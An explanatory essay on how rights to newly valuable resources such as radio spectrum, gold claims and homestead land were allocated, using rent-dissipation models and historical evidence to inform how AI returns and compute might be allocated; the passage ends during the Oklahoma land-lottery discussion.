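# How property in newly valuable resources was settled, and what that means for AI returns and compute

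## What has to be settled when a resource first becomes valuable

A newly valuable resource is something that gains economic value, usually through a new technology, before anyone has a clear right to it. Examples include radio frequencies, the minerals and farmland of the American West, internet domain names and satellite orbits. In each case, somebody had to decide who could claim the resource, on what terms, and who kept the gain. The same questions now arise for AI returns (all the income that flows to the owners of AI systems and their inputs) and compute (the processing capacity that trains and runs AI, including the chips, buildings and electricity behind it). In *Growth at the Resource Frontier*, Beraja and Yuchtman (2026) group the online text that trains language models with oil and radio, and find that in such cases rights often follow the innovation.

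Nobody in 1900 would have paid for a radio frequency. Heinrich Hertz had produced radio waves in the 1880s, but Guglielmo Marconi did not get a Morse signal across the Atlantic until 1901, and regular broadcasting began about twenty years later. *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (Hazlett, 1990) counts 3 licensed American broadcasting stations in September 1921 and 576 at the end of 1922. In November 1925 Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, told a radio industry conference that 578 stations were sharing 89 wavelengths, that no channel was free, and that more than 175 applications were waiting (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Proceedings of the Fourth National Radio Conference*, 1926).

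By then a frequency had a market price, even though licences were free. Hoover's department had all but stopped issuing new ones, so a newcomer had to buy a station that already held one. Hazlett reports that the Chicago Tribune bought a local station for $50,000 in 1924. Two years later, after the department turned down an application from the Chicago Federation of Labor, a witness told Congress that the federation faced a market price of $250,000. Part of those prices would have been for equipment and an audience, and it is hard to know how much. In 1926 AT&T sold the New York station WEAF to RCA for $1 million, and Hazlett, following an earlier historian, attributes $800,000 of this to the frequency. The Federal Communications Commission's *Report on Chain Broadcasting* (1941) instead describes the $800,000 as a sum AT&T would have to repay if it returned to broadcasting within seven years.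 The sale also included nearly all of AT&T's network business, so the figure is a poor measure of what the frequency alone was worth, though it was clearly worth a good deal.

### Five questions inside "who owns it?"

Hoover told the conference that limiting the number of stations meant determining "who shall occupy these channels, in what manner, and under what test". It helps to separate five questions, all of which were open in American radio in 1925.

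1. Who may claim? At the time, anyone who could raise the money to build a station. Hoover wanted applicants to show a public benefit first.
2. How much may each claimant have? Two Washington stations, WRC and WCAP, held one wavelength between them and worked out the hours themselves. Hoover thought half a dozen full-time stations would serve a town better than 18 on a third of the time each.
3. On what conditions? The department revoked the licences of stations that failed to broadcast regularly. This is a use requirement, a condition that a claimant must work, settle or deploy by a deadline or lose the claim.
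4. For how long? Hoover opposed freezing the present users in place, which he thought would hand each of them a monopoly of a channel.
5. Who keeps the rent, meaning (roughly, for now) the income that comes from holding the scarce thing itself? Hoover had warned an earlier conference, in words that American Heritage's *Radio Gets Policeman* reprints, against "national regret" at having parted with "so great a national asset".

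Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. Hoover regarded it as settled policy that the public, through the government, owned the channels. That addressed title but not rent, and the seller of a Chicago station still collected the value of a publicly owned channel.

### Property rights, rent and open access

A property right is a claim that other people will back. In *Toward a Theory of Property Rights*, the economist Demsetz (1967) describes an owner as someone who has the community's consent to act in particular ways and expects the community to stop others from interfering. That consent can cover few or many actions. A broadcaster in 1925 could transmit on a channel and, in practice, sell it along with the station, but could not count on keeping it.

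Rent is income from owning or controlling something scarce, above what was needed to bring it into use. Suppose a station sells its airtime for 100, and its labour and capital cost 60, including a normal return to the investors. The remaining 40 is rent. Since 60 is enough to secure the labour and capital, the station will broadcast whether the 40 goes to the licence holder, to whoever sold the station, or to the treasury.

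This only works if the 60 covers every cost, including failed attempts. After Edwin Drake drilled the first Pennsylvania oil well in 1859, others rushed to drill, and fifteen months later about seventy-five wells were producing and many more holes were dry. If the 60 leaves out the money spent on dry holes, part of the 40 is really the cost of finding the oil, and a government that collected all of the 40 would discourage further exploration. AI returns need the same care, since only part of them is rent.

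Estimates of real rents are therefore rough. Beraja and Yuchtman estimate that about two-thirds of American broadcasters' earnings came from frequencies they had received for free. They divide the value of the spectrum, which they put at 6 percent of the industry's revenue over time, by the industry's operating margin, which they put at 9 percent. If the margin were 12 percent, the share would fall to half.

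Under open access, anyone may use a resource and nobody may exclude others. This tends to destroy rent. *Original Assignment of Private Property* (Bouckaert 1999) illustrates how with people who draw water from a river in a dry region. Each person bears a cost of 10, and the more people there are, the less each gets.

| Users | Cost per user | Average return per user | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
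| 10 | 10 | 100 | 900 |
| 30 | 10 | 80 | 2,100 |
| 50 | 10 | 60 | 2,500 |
| 60 | 10 | 50 | 2,400 |
| 70 | 10 | 35 | 1,750 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The best number of users is 50, and each of them clears 50. But ten more people will come, because each newcomer can still clear 40. They gain 400 between them. The first fifty lose 10 each, or 500, and the newcomers have no reason to care about that. Entry stops only at 90, when nobody clears anything. Someone with the power to hold the number at 50 would have 2,500 to keep or share out, which is the economic case for giving somebody that power. (Rivals can also use up a rent before anyone draws any water, by racing to claim the river. This is rent dissipation.)

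It also matters whether the right attaches to a stock or a flow. An oil field is a stock, and the barrel pumped from it is a flow. The owner of the stock can decide when to pump and expects to have next year's oil too, while the owner of the flow has only the oil already out of the ground. In 1889 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that gas belonged to a landowner only while it stayed under that owner's land. If it came up a neighbour's well, it belonged to the neighbour. Under that rule a landowner who waits may lose the gas, so everyone has a reason to pump early. As Bouckaert explains, the law tends to grant rights only in the flow where controlling the whole stock would cost too much, which leaves the stock exposed to the river problem. Stock and flow are easier to separate with compute. A company that owns chips holds a stock, and a customer who rents an hour of processing buys a flow.

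### Why property rights appear, and what that leaves open

Demsetz gave the standard explanation of when open access gives way to property. A hunter who takes a beaver leaves fewer for everyone else and does not compensate them. Economists call this uncompensated effect an externality. Property makes the owner bear it, because the owner of a hunting ground who kills too many animals this year has fewer next year. But marking out boundaries, agreeing on them and keeping poachers off take effort and money. Demsetz argued that property rights develop when the gain from making people bear these effects exceeds the effort and money required. New technology and new markets usually bring this about.

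His main evidence came from the anthropologist Eleanor Leacock's work on the Montagnais of the Quebec region. French missionaries who recorded their life in the 1630s and 1640s described nothing like private landholding. Then European traders began buying furs, which made the animals more valuable and increased hunting. By the early eighteenth century bands were allotting hunting grounds, at first temporarily. An account from 1723 describes hunters marking trees with their crests to show the limits of their grounds, and by the middle of the century the territories were fairly stable. No such system developed on the southwestern plains, where the animals had no comparable commercial value and wandered so far that keeping them on one person's land would have taken a great deal of effort. The theory can therefore explain why property appeared in one place and not the other, which counts in its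 favour.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. In *The Evolution of Property Rights*, the legal scholar Krier (2008) points out that the Montagnais rule against trespass covered only hunting for sale, so a hungry man could kill and eat the beavers on another family's land. The territories were supposed to prevent overhunting, but they did not stop it. Krier also notes that a rise in a resource's value need not lead to individual ownership. A group might keep the resource in common and exclude outsiders or regulate its use.

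For allocation, though, the main difficulty is that Demsetz does not explain who gets the rights. To show how private land would work, he hands out titles at random, in parcels of random size, and lets the owners trade. This is reasonable for his purpose, because if owners can bargain easily, the land will end up with whoever can use it best, regardless of who had it first. But the first owner gets paid for it. In the example of the station, the theory gives a reason for somebody to hold a right to the 40, but not for any particular person to hold it. Hazlett makes a related point about radio, where he separates defining channels so that stations do not interfere from choosing who gets them.

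The fight over who gets property rights affects when they appear, so Demsetz's explanation of when they appear can't treat distribution as a separate subject. Wyman (2005), in *From Fur to Fish*, argues that accounts like Demsetz's neglect the state and the political process that often creates property. *Rights Based Management of Tuna Fisheries* reports that governments often adopt property rights in fisheries only after the stock has deteriorated and much of the rent has gone, and that allocation is the most controversial step because it creates winners and losers. A defender of Demsetz could save the thesis by counting these disputes as part of the cost of setting up property, but unless somebody can estimate that cost in advance, almost any delay will then fit the thesis.

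### The rules on offer

Most owners got what they have from an earlier owner. Follow the transfers back far enough, as Open Casebook's *Allocation* does, and the first link has to be something other than a transfer. These are the main rules that have supplied it, along with some that limit or adjust what the first holder gets:

- First possession gives an unowned thing to the first person to take or use it.
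- Equal parcels divide a resource into lots of one size, which people earn by meeting set terms, such as living on the land.
- First-come registration gives a right to the first person whose valid request reaches an official register.
- A licence is permission from the state to use a resource for a term, without ownership of it.
- An auction gives the right to the highest bidder.
- A lottery picks among the applicants at random.
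- Accession gives a new thing to the owner of the thing it is most closely tied to, as a calf belongs to the cow's owner.
- Grandfathering gives existing users rights under a new regime because they were already there.
- The public trust doctrine holds that the state keeps certain resources for the public and cannot freely give them away.
- Common heritage is the principle in international law that a resource belongs to humanity and its benefits must be shared.

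Real systems mix different ways of allocating rights. Hoover's Commerce Department gave out radio channels roughly in order of arrival, issued them as licences, and recognised the buyer as the new licence holder when a station was sold.

### Three ways a precedent can constrain

A government's past decision to allocate a resource by one of these rules can limit what a government may do with the next resource. The limit can be legal or political, or the earlier decision can serve only as an analogy. Every later section uses this distinction.

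A precedent is legally binding when a court or a constitution enforces it. In 1923 a federal appeals court ruled that Hoover had no authority to refuse a broadcasting licence, even though he thought the airwaves were full, because Congress had given him no standard for choosing among applicants. He kept stalling applications and largely got away with it for three years, so even a legal constraint depends on somebody going back to court. The US Constitution imposes a more lasting constraint by requiring the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. A state that has given a resource away outright may therefore have to buy it back.

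A precedent constrains politically when people who hold rights, or merely expectations, can block a change. The 1925 radio conference shows how little legal right they need. A committee rejected widening the broadcasting band to relieve crowding, partly because the extra channels would have had to come from the amateurs, and partly because the change would have made millions of receiving sets at least partly obsolete. The listeners who had bought those sets owned no part of the spectrum. Hoover recalled that there had been only 600,000 sets four years earlier (Hoover Presidential Library, *Hoover and the Growth of Radio*, 2026). The National Association of Broadcasters, whose members held free, revocable licences, asked that any new law give "due consideration" to existing stations, which was closer to grandfathering.

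The third kind, analogy, is weaker because it persuades only as far as the new case shares the feature that made the old rule sensible. The Pennsylvania court reached its ruling on gas by comparing gas to wild animals, which also escape without their owner's consent, though it wondered whether the comparison was "too fanciful". Its ruling then became law for gas in Pennsylvania. In 1926 an Illinois court also used analogy to decide a dispute over radio. It called the situation "new and novel", looked to older kinds of property that the law already protected, and recognised the prior claim of the Chicago Tribune's station to its frequency. Neither ruling binds anyone allocating compute today. Someone could still argue from the gas case, but they would have to explain why its rule should apply to chips, which don't move across property boundaries by themselves as gas does.

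## First possession: mining claims and the cost of racing

The Illinois court that sided with the Chicago Tribune's station in 1926 applied a version of first possession, and other courts have applied the rule to foxes, whales, streams and shipwrecks. Each time, the court had to decide what counted as taking the thing. A New York court held in 1805 that a hunter had to catch a fox or mortally wound it, and that chasing it was not enough. In 1992 a federal appeals court held that a salvage company could gain rights in a ship on the ocean floor by viewing it through a submersible camera.

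*Right on Time* (Oliar and Stern, 2019) places such rulings on a timeline from the first preparations to the final use. A right awarded early may go to someone who never manages to use what they claimed. If the right is awarded late, several people may spend money on the same prize, or nobody may try, because a rival could profit from the work.

### Why the first taker?

John Locke argued that people own their labour, so someone who gathers acorns under an oak has joined that labour to the acorns and owns them. He held that they became the gatherer's when they were first gathered, because "if the first gathering made them not his, nothing else could." The argument is weakest where it moves from owning the labour to owning the whole resource. Gathering may earn a reward for the work, but it is harder to see how digging earns the rent, the part of a gold deposit's value that was there before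 anyone dug. Locke also required the taker to leave enough, and as good, for others, a test that claims to a newly scarce resource will usually fail.

The legal scholar Richard Epstein defended first possession because it gives clear title: each thing needs one owner, and apart from the occasional tie, only one person was first. Haddock, in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*, replies that any rule that ranks people on a single scale also picks out one owner. One such rule, which he calls "mightiest possession", has settled far more titles in history than first possession has. The Normans, for example, took England knowing that the Saxons had been there before them. First possession itself relies on force, because somebody has to recognise the first taker and turn everyone else away. Native Americans were first in the American interior, but the government with the power to enforce their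 claims did not recognise them as owners.

Carol Rose, in *Possession as the Origin of Property* (1985), treated possession as a kind of communication. People who fence, stake or plough land are telling others to keep off, and the law rewards them for making the claim plain because clear claims prevent quarrels and make trade easier. This explains well why a gold miner had to leave tools in the hole. But a signal only works on people who understand it, and, as Rose noted, European settlers often did not recognize Native hunting and seasonal farming as possession. A stake could also mark a claim to ten feet or to the whole valley, so something else has to settle how much each person gets.

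### What a race costs

All three arguments leave out the cost of claiming a resource first. The economist Yoram Barzel analyzed this cost for inventions in 1968, and Haddock applied the same reasoning to land. Suppose a plot will be worth farming in ten years. Anyone who waits ten years will find somebody else on it, so people go early and put up with poor harvests to own the good ones later. Competition makes them settle earlier and earlier, until the early losses cancel the later gains.

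Lueck and Miceli (2004), in *Property Law*, give the algebra. Take a claim that costs 100 to make. Its yearly yield starts at 2 and grows 5 percent a year, and the interest rate is 10 percent, with both rates compounding continuously. In today's money, a claim made in year t is worth

V(t) = 40 × e^(−0.05t) − 100 × e^(−0.10t)

The first term is the value of every yield from year t onwards. The 40 is the starting yield of 2 divided by 0.05, the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate. The second term is the cost of claiming.

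Someone with no rivals can choose the best date. Waiting a year gives up that year's yield but saves a year's interest on the 100, which is 10, so it pays to wait until the yield reaches 10. That happens when e^(0.05t) = 5, in year 32.2. Waiting until then makes the claim worth 40/5 − 100/25 = 4 at year 0.

With many identical rivals, anyone who plans to move in year 32 will lose to someone who moves in year 31, who will lose to someone who moves in year 30. The date keeps moving earlier until the claim is worth exactly what it costs. At these rates a claim is worth 20 times its current yield, so it is worth 100 when the yield reaches 5. The yield reaches 5 when e^(0.05t) = 2.5, in year 18.3, and the net present value is then 40/2.5 − 100/6.25 = 0. The race brings the claim into use about fourteen years too soon and dissipates the entire net present value of 4.

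The result changes if one claimant has lower costs than the rest. Someone who can make the claim for 60 would ideally wait until the yield reached 6, in year 22, and would make 6.67. With rivals whose cost is 100, that person has to move just before year 18.3 and makes 16 − 9.6 = 6.4, or 96 percent of the best outcome. The same sum for other costs gives:

| Cost to the cheapest claimant | Best year to claim | Value in that year | Value just before year 18.3 | Share kept |
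|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32.2 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 90 | 30.1 | 4.44 | 1.60 | 36% |
| 80 | 27.7 | 5.00 | 3.20 | 64% |
| 70 | 25.1 | 5.71 | 4.80 | 84% |
| 60 | 22.0 | 6.67 | 6.40 | 96% |
| 50 | 18.3 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 100% |

So a race wastes less when claimants' costs differ, and the saving depends on the gap between the lowest cost and the next lowest. If two people could each claim for 60, they would race each other back to year 8 and neither would gain anything. Lueck and Miceli add that rivals may spend money to copy the leader's advantage, which brings the waste back, although luck and talent are hard to copy. The saving also goes entirely to the person who already had the advantage, so a rule that limits waste can still be unfair.

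Lueck (1995) argues in *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law* that where claimants might race, the law tends to award possession at the point where they differ most. Evidence on how much real races waste is mixed. *Rationing by Racing and the Oklahoma Land Rushes* finds, from more than 73,000 homestead claims, that people raced faster for better land, as the theory predicts. *The Economics of First Possession Rights to a Heterogeneous Resource* argues that even a rush for western water rights need not have wasted the rent, because nobody knew where the best sites were and each claim gave later claimants information.

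Haddock would have the government take title to a resource that everyone knows exists and sell it when it is ready for use. He made an exception for undiscovered resources, because people need a reason to look for them and the hope of owning the find is one. He thought this exception applied to inventions and only rarely to land. Gold seems to fall somewhere in between, because anyone can see the hill but not whether there is gold in it.

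### The California camps

James Marshall found gold at Sutter's mill on 24 January 1848, nine days before the peace treaty that gave California to the United States. In February the American military commander, Colonel Richard Mason, apparently unaware of the find, abolished the Mexican rules for acquiring mines. *Gold Rush Legacy* (Clay and Wright, 2012) recounts that he put nothing in their place. *The California Gold Rush* (Umbeck, 1977) points out that the miners were therefore trespassers on federal land until 1866. Mason was in no position to evict them. His soldiers earned $7 a month, and their number fell from about 1,059 in April 1847 to about 660 at the end of 1848, partly through desertion.

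At first, miners had no claims. *Gold Rushes Are All the Same* (McDowell 2012) retells the story of a man who struck gold in October 1848 while digging a hole for a tent pole. As soon as word got out, about forty picks were at work around him. By 1849, miners generally accepted that nobody should touch a hole with tools in it. McDowell compares this to leaving a coat on a seat in a busy coffee shop, which holds the seat for a few minutes but not for the afternoon.

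At least 176,000 people arrived by 1850, and miners in each district began to hold meetings and write codes. Clay and Wright counted the rules in 52 codes from 1850 to 1852. The table shows their counts alongside examples, some from *The Extralegal Origins of First Possession*, which draws on 128 codes from 1850 to 1867.

| Subject | Codes with a rule, out of 52 | What miners had to do |
|---|---|---|
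| Size | 52 | Keep to the limit, in the first codes about 10 by 10 to 15 by 15 feet |
| Number of claims | 47 | Usually hold only one |
| Working | 42 | In Springfield, work one day in three during the mining season |
| Recording | 33 | Register with a local recorder, though many seem not to have bothered |
| Marking | 30 | At Gold Mountain, drive a two-foot stake at least halfway into the ground |
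| Definition of abandonment | 4 | Avoid staying away too long, often three or five days |

Once a claim lapsed, anyone who did not already have one could take it. A miner gained the right to a claim by discovery and kept it by working the claim. The lawyer Henry Halleck wrote in 1860 that both principles came from the mining laws of Spain and Mexico, so the miners had largely rebuilt the system that Mason abolished. Locke also based ownership on labour, but in the camps a miner lost the right when he stopped working the claim.

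### Force or turnover

Umbeck treats the codes as contracts that miners made once the gold was valuable enough to justify negotiating and enforcing them. In a 1981 book he went further and argued that the codes gave each miner roughly what he could have held by fighting. As McDowell explains the theory, a man could spend his day digging or seizing ground from his neighbours. He would stop expanding when another yard was worth less than the digging he gave up to take it. Rational miners could foresee the result, write it into a code and skip the fight. The work rule then kept enough men in camp to defend everyone's claims.

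Some of the evidence fits the theory. The mining codes set equal limits for men who were about equally dangerous to each other. Clay and Wright confirm that the rules varied with local conditions, as the theory requires. The equality ended where one group could overpower another, and Americans used force to expel miners of other ethnic groups.

McDowell's objection that Americans hardly ever fought each other over claims does little to weaken a theory in which people make rules to avoid fighting. The fact itself is also in some doubt, because *The Extralegal Origins of First Possession* describes fairly regular bloodshed in the absence of formal law. Her point about guns is stronger. If a dispute can end in a shooting, a miner who tries to seize another yard risks more than an hour or two of lost digging, and the calculation that was supposed to determine the size of a claim no longer works.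 The timing is also a problem, because two-thirds of the codes on which the theory is based date from after the rush.

Clay and Wright start from the observation that miners spent their time looking for somewhere better. A miner typically worked a claim until he could judge it, decided it was ordinary and moved on in the hope of finding one of the few rich deposits. For miners who moved like this, the useful rule was one that set when someone else could take over a claim. The mining codes allowed a miner to take over a claim whose holder had stopped working it. This was called claim jumping, and it was the most common way to get a claim.

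One Tuolumne County code from 1851 has nine articles, and seven of them limit what a miner may hold or say what he must do to keep it. A miner who returned to find someone else on his claim had to show that he had followed the work rules, not just that he had been there first. Men without claims could vote at camp meetings, so a code that let the earliest arrivals keep everything would have had trouble passing. *Order Without Law?* (Clay and Wright 2004) describes the result as chronic insecurity and litigation.

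Only 4 of the 52 codes define abandonment, which is odd if, as they argue, the codes were mainly about replacing one holder with another. They answer that the codes merely added to customs that every miner knew. That is plausible, since judges also relied on custom, but it means that the written codes are only part of the evidence. Their reading still seems better than the theory of force, which explains why claims were small but does not easily explain why a man should lose his after a few idle days. Force may have decided who got to be a miner, with the codes governing the people who remained.

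Zerbe and Anderson (2001), in *Culture and Fairness in the Development of Institutions*, offer a third explanation, that the miners built their rules around shared ideas about equality and reward for work. McDowell replies that people back East also thought ordinary land ownership was fair, and it let owners leave land idle. She also finds small claims that lapsed without use in the gold rushes of 1980s Brazil and 1990s Benin, where the miners had not copied California. She attributes the rules to geology. The gold lay near the surface, where cheap tools could reach it, and keeping thousands of people away from it was nearly impossible. If she is right, the camps are a poor analogy for compute, which is expensive to build and easy to guard.

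### Who could not claim

Miners gave equal claims only to people they accepted. Eight of the 52 early codes restricted foreigners. In April 1850 the California legislature imposed a licence fee of $20 a month on miners who were not citizens, nearly three times a soldier's pay. Merchants and newspaper editors protested, and Clay and Wright take this as a sign that people who sold to miners wanted as many miners as possible. The legislature repealed the fee in 1851 and brought it back the next year at $3. Miners could also exclude people informally, which could be quicker. McDowell reports a case from 1848 in which four American volunteers saw a Mexican miner make a rich find, dug in on each side of him and forced him out.

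Native Californians had the strongest claim to have been there first. Mason estimated in August 1848 that they made up more than half of the roughly 4,000 men at the diggings. Within a few years newcomers had driven most of them out, often violently. Haddock observes that first possession works only for people with the standing to call on the law for help. An 1850 California statute barred the conviction of any white man on the testimony of an Indian, so a Native miner who lost a claim to a white miner had little chance of recovering it in court.

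### From camp rules to the Mining Law of 1872

Congress could have charged miners for California's gold. The federal government had begun leasing lead mines in the Midwest for a 10 percent royalty in the 1820s, but miners and smelters stopped paying in the 1830s and the government could not make them. California was even further from Washington. After 1849 Congress considered licences, leases, auctions and the sale of small plots, but adopted none of them. Statehood in 1850 then gave California its own members of Congress, who opposed anything that might slow mining or take money out of the region.

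Meanwhile, the camp rules were gaining legal force. In 1851 California told its courts to decide mining cases by local custom where it did not conflict with the state's constitution and laws. The federal act of 1866 opened public mineral land to citizens and to people who had declared their intention to become citizens. Only white immigrants could then naturalise, which excluded the Chinese, one of the largest groups of foreign-born miners in the West. According to Umbeck, a claimant filed under the local rules and waited 90 days for objections. If nobody objected, the claimant could buy the land for $5 an acre plus the cost of a survey. Each claim could run 200 feet along a vein, and the discoverer of a new vein got another 200 feet.

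The General Mining Law of 1872 kept this approach, with the following steps:

1. Discovery: the claimant finds a valuable mineral on federal land that is open to claims.
2. Location: the claimant marks the boundaries and records the claim.
3. Yearly work: the claimant does at least $100 worth of labour or improvements each year, or others may claim the ground.
4. Patent: after $500 worth of work, the claimant may buy full title from the government, for $5 an acre on a vein and $2.50 on loose deposits such as gravel.

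The government takes no royalty. In the 1990s Congress replaced the yearly work with a fee for most claimants and stopped the government from accepting new patent applications, but western senators have blocked repeated attempts to add a royalty.

A camp miner could lose his claim by leaving it for a week, but a patent holder owns the ground outright and never has to mine it. Morriss and Meiners, who defend the law, describe in *Legal Alchemy* a claimant who paid the government $2.50 an acre in 1983, or $400 in total, to patent 160 acres near a Colorado ski resort. Nobody mined the land, and it was later worth $11,000 an acre, or about $1.8 million.

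Their defence is that a mining company pays for its title by searching. It may spend as much as a million dollars to find and evaluate a deposit, and the country learns, at no cost to the treasury, where the minerals are. This is Haddock's exception for things that nobody has yet found, and it has some force for deposits that are hard to find. But a race wastes search spending, because if five companies survey the same hill, society pays five times for much the same knowledge. The defence also does not apply to the ski-resort land, whose value had little to do with any mineral. Ehrman (2023), in *Natural Resource Property Customs*, adds that the government does not know how much the hard-rock mines on this land produce, which makes it difficult to estimate the rent it has given up.

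Clay and Wright accept that parts of the record look like a wasteful race. By the end of 1850 about 3 percent of American-born men aged 20 to 40 were probably in California, and according to McDowell most miners lost money even at the height of the rush. But the search also led to new discoveries. Gold prospectors found Nevada's silver by accident, silver mining led to Montana's copper, and by the 1890s national gold output had passed its gold-rush peak. The worked example leaves out this benefit because it assumes that the yield grows at 5 percent whatever anyone does. Still, the growth of western mining does not show that Congress had to give away the rent to get it. The government was also paying for geological surveys in those decades, and it is hard to say how much a modest royalty would have reduced prospecting.

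Morriss and Meiners would extend the same approach to radio frequencies, giving them to whoever finds a way to use them. The 1872 law covers only certain minerals on federal land. For other resources it is at most an analogy, and a useful one only where someone has to search for something unowned. A chip belongs to its manufacturer from the start, so a first taker has nothing to discover.

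## Equal parcels earned by settlement: the homestead laws

Farmland, unlike gold, did not have to be found, and the federal government surveyed it before taking claims. The Homestead Act of 1862 offered settlers up to 160 acres each, a quarter of a square mile, if they lived on the land and farmed it for five years. The size limit was the same for every claimant. The first to file for a plot got it, but had to meet the residence and farming requirements to keep it.

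### From filing to title

The Act admitted heads of families and people aged 21 or over, provided they were citizens or had declared that they meant to become citizens, and had never taken up arms against the Union. Widows and single women qualified, as the Center for Great Plains Studies' *homesteading research* page notes, and so did married women who headed a household. A claim went through four steps:

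1. Survey: government surveyors divided the land into square-mile sections. What the government did not reserve or sell at auction then opened to individual claims.
2. Filing: the settler chose a plot, registered it at the local land office and paid a fee.
3. Residence: the settler lived there for five years, built a house and farmed.
4. Title: the settler "proved up", meaning that he or she showed the land office that the work was done, and received full ownership.

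The same offices sold the same land for cash at $1.25 an acre. Allen and Leonard (2024) explain in *Late Homesteading* that land worth less than this attracted only homesteaders, since a buyer would have lost money on it. Land worth more attracted both buyers and homesteaders, and whoever reached the office first got it. A full claim would have cost $200 in cash, so that was the most a homesteader could save in return for five years of residence. Homesteaders could also pay the cash price to take title early, after six months at first and after 14 months from 1891.

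Arrington's *Homesteading by the Numbers* (2007) counts about 4 million claims and 270 million acres, a tenth of the country's land. Sources disagree on how many claimants got title. The Center for Great Plains Studies puts the number of titles at about 1.6 million, or 40 percent of Arrington's claims. The copy of Arrington's list in Homestead Congress' *Homesteading by the Numbers* (2008) also gives 40 percent, but the current version gives more than half. *Homesteading the Plains* (2017), by Edwards, Friefeld and Wingo of the University of Nebraska, found that between 55 and 63 percent of claimants before 1900 got title, according to the Cleveland Review of Books' *Revisiting an Origin Story* (2019). The 40 percent figure and the pre-1900 figure could both be right if later settlers, who often got drier land, failed more often.

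### How common was fraud?

A settler could cheat by swearing he had lived for five years in a cabin he had hardly slept in, or by filing on behalf of a rancher who wanted more than 160 acres. According to Prairie Public (2018), many historians believed that homesteaders who succeeded had mostly done so by defrauding the government.

The evidence of homestead fraud was thin because few scholars could work through the paper case files in the National Archives. Most relied on anecdotes or on annual reports by overworked land office clerks. Edwards, Friefeld and Wingo instead used digitised case files from ten Nebraska townships. Their highest estimate, reprinted in Far Outliers' *Did Homesteading Cause Dispossession of Indian Lands?*, is that 8.5 percent of completed claims there may have been fraudulent, and the true share could be about half that. They give much of the credit for the low rate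 to neighbours, who, unlike officials in Washington, could see whether anyone lived in the cabin.

Findings from ten farming townships don't generalize well to forest land, where a claimant could cut the timber and leave. The files also cover only completed claims, and the file for a skillful fraud would look legitimate. Even so, the older view wasn't based on a comparable count.

The three authors also corrected a much-repeated estimate by the historian Fred Shannon that fewer than a sixth of new farms began as homesteads. They put the share at 32.6 percent for all 29 homesteading states and 63.9 percent for the 17 western ones (extract in Far Outliers, 2023). The western homesteads accounted for only a third of the new farmland, however, which implies that the average western farm with some other origin was about three and a half times as large as the average homestead there.

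### Too small for dry land

The equal limit of 160 acres suited the Midwest, with its rich soil and reliable rain, but by the 1930s agricultural economists thought that a farm on the Great Plains needed about 1,280 acres. Congress had raised the limit to 320 acres in 1909 for land that nobody could irrigate, but about two-thirds of plains farms were still under 500 acres when the great drought began in 1930.

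*Small Farms, Externalities, and the Dust Bowl of the 1930s* (Hansen and Libecap, 2003) connects these small farms to the dust storms that followed. A farmer could slow the wind by leaving strips of land unplanted, with the old stubble standing. Each strip reduced his crop, and on a small farm much of the soil it sheltered belonged to the neighbour downwind. Small farmers therefore tended to plant nearly all their land. Sand from their fields then buried the strips that more careful neighbours had left.

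Hansen and Libecap tested this with farm census data from plains counties where crops took up at least 40 percent of the farmland. For 1935 their model gives these results:

| Average farm size in the county | Estimated share of cropland left fallow |
|---|---|
| 512 acres (the actual average) | 14% |
| 758 acres | 24% |
| 1,526 acres | 36% |

Soil officials recommended leaving between a third and a half of the land fallow. Farmers left less land fallow in counties where farm sizes varied more, which fits the idea that small farms undermined larger farms' efforts to protect the soil. Using erosion maps from 1934 and controlling for rainfall, wind and sandy soil, Hansen and Libecap estimated that a typical county had a 26 percent chance of severe erosion, compared with 58 percent for a county that planted all its farmland.

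The evidence linking small farms to erosion is stronger than the evidence linking the Homestead Act to small farms. Hansen and Libecap call the small farms largely a legacy of the Act, but their tests use farm size and do not compare homesteaded counties with others. By 1935 the average farm was more than three times the size of an original claim. Most of their data are county averages, and their main farm-level source is a survey of 263 farms in North Dakota. Larger parcels would not have been enough, because fully controlling wind erosion required coordinating farmers across 50,000 acres or more. Soil conservation districts provided this coordination after 1937, and could start work on an uncooperative farmer's land and charge him for it.

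Farmers could have enlarged their farms by buying each other out, but they did so slowly. Libecap and Hansen (2001), in *U.S. Land Policy, Property Rights, and the Dust Bowl of the 1930s*, attribute the delay partly to local politicians who wanted to keep the population dense. Equal shares of compute would have the same problem if one share were too small to train a useful model, although people can pool rented processing time far more easily than they can combine farms.

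It is harder to tell whether homesteading still affects the land today. A simple comparison with purchased land would mislead, because buyers could pick sites with commercial prospects while homesteaders had to farm. *Property right acquisition and path dependence* (Allen and Leonard, 2021) found that the two kinds of land tended to have similar physical characteristics within a state, which makes a comparison fairer. But it also holds that homesteading dominated where land was worth little, so part of any difference today is probably due to the land rather than the rule. Most earlier research used county totals, which don't show who the settlers were or which land each of them chose (*Individual Level and Farm Level Homesteading Characteristics*, 2023).

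### Racing for equal parcels in Oklahoma

Parcels of equal size rarely have equal value, since one may have a stream and good soil while the next has neither. If the first to arrive can choose, people will race for the better land. At noon on 22 April 1889, the government opened 1.9 million acres in Oklahoma, and about 50,000 people rushed in, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. The land was enough for fewer than 12,000 full parcels, but many in the crowd wanted town plots, and land records suggest that far fewer people raced for farms than the newspapers reported. Others had slipped in early and hidden on the best land. Officials could legally deny these "sooners" a claim, but somebody had to prove when they had arrived.

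| Opening | Method | Land |
|---|---|---|
| April 1889 | Run | 1.9 million acres of Indian Territory not assigned to a tribe |
| September 1891 | Two runs | Iowa, Sac and Fox, Potawatomi and Shawnee land |
| April 1892 | Run | 4.3 million acres of Cheyenne and Arapaho land |
| September 1893 | Run | 6.3 million acres of Cherokee grazing land |
| May 1895 | Run | 183,000 acres of Kickapoo land |
| July–August 1901 | Lottery | More than 2 million acres of Wichita-Caddo, Comanche, Kiowa and Apache land |
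| December 1906 | Sealed bids | About 500,000 acres near the Red River |

*Rationing by Racing and the Oklahoma Land Rushes*, which draws on five of the runs and the lottery, found that people raced faster for better land and where racing was cheaper. At least part of the saving from cheaper racing therefore went into more speed, as rent dissipation predicts, instead of leaving the winners with more of the land's value. The paper infers the waste from how fast people moved, so it does not show how much they spent.

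In 1901 the government switched to a lottery. Interior Secretary Ethan Allen Hitchcock wanted to end the "old method of wild scramble". HistoryNet reports that he associated it with lawlessness and contested claims. More than 160,000 people registered in July, and officials drew about 6,500 names.

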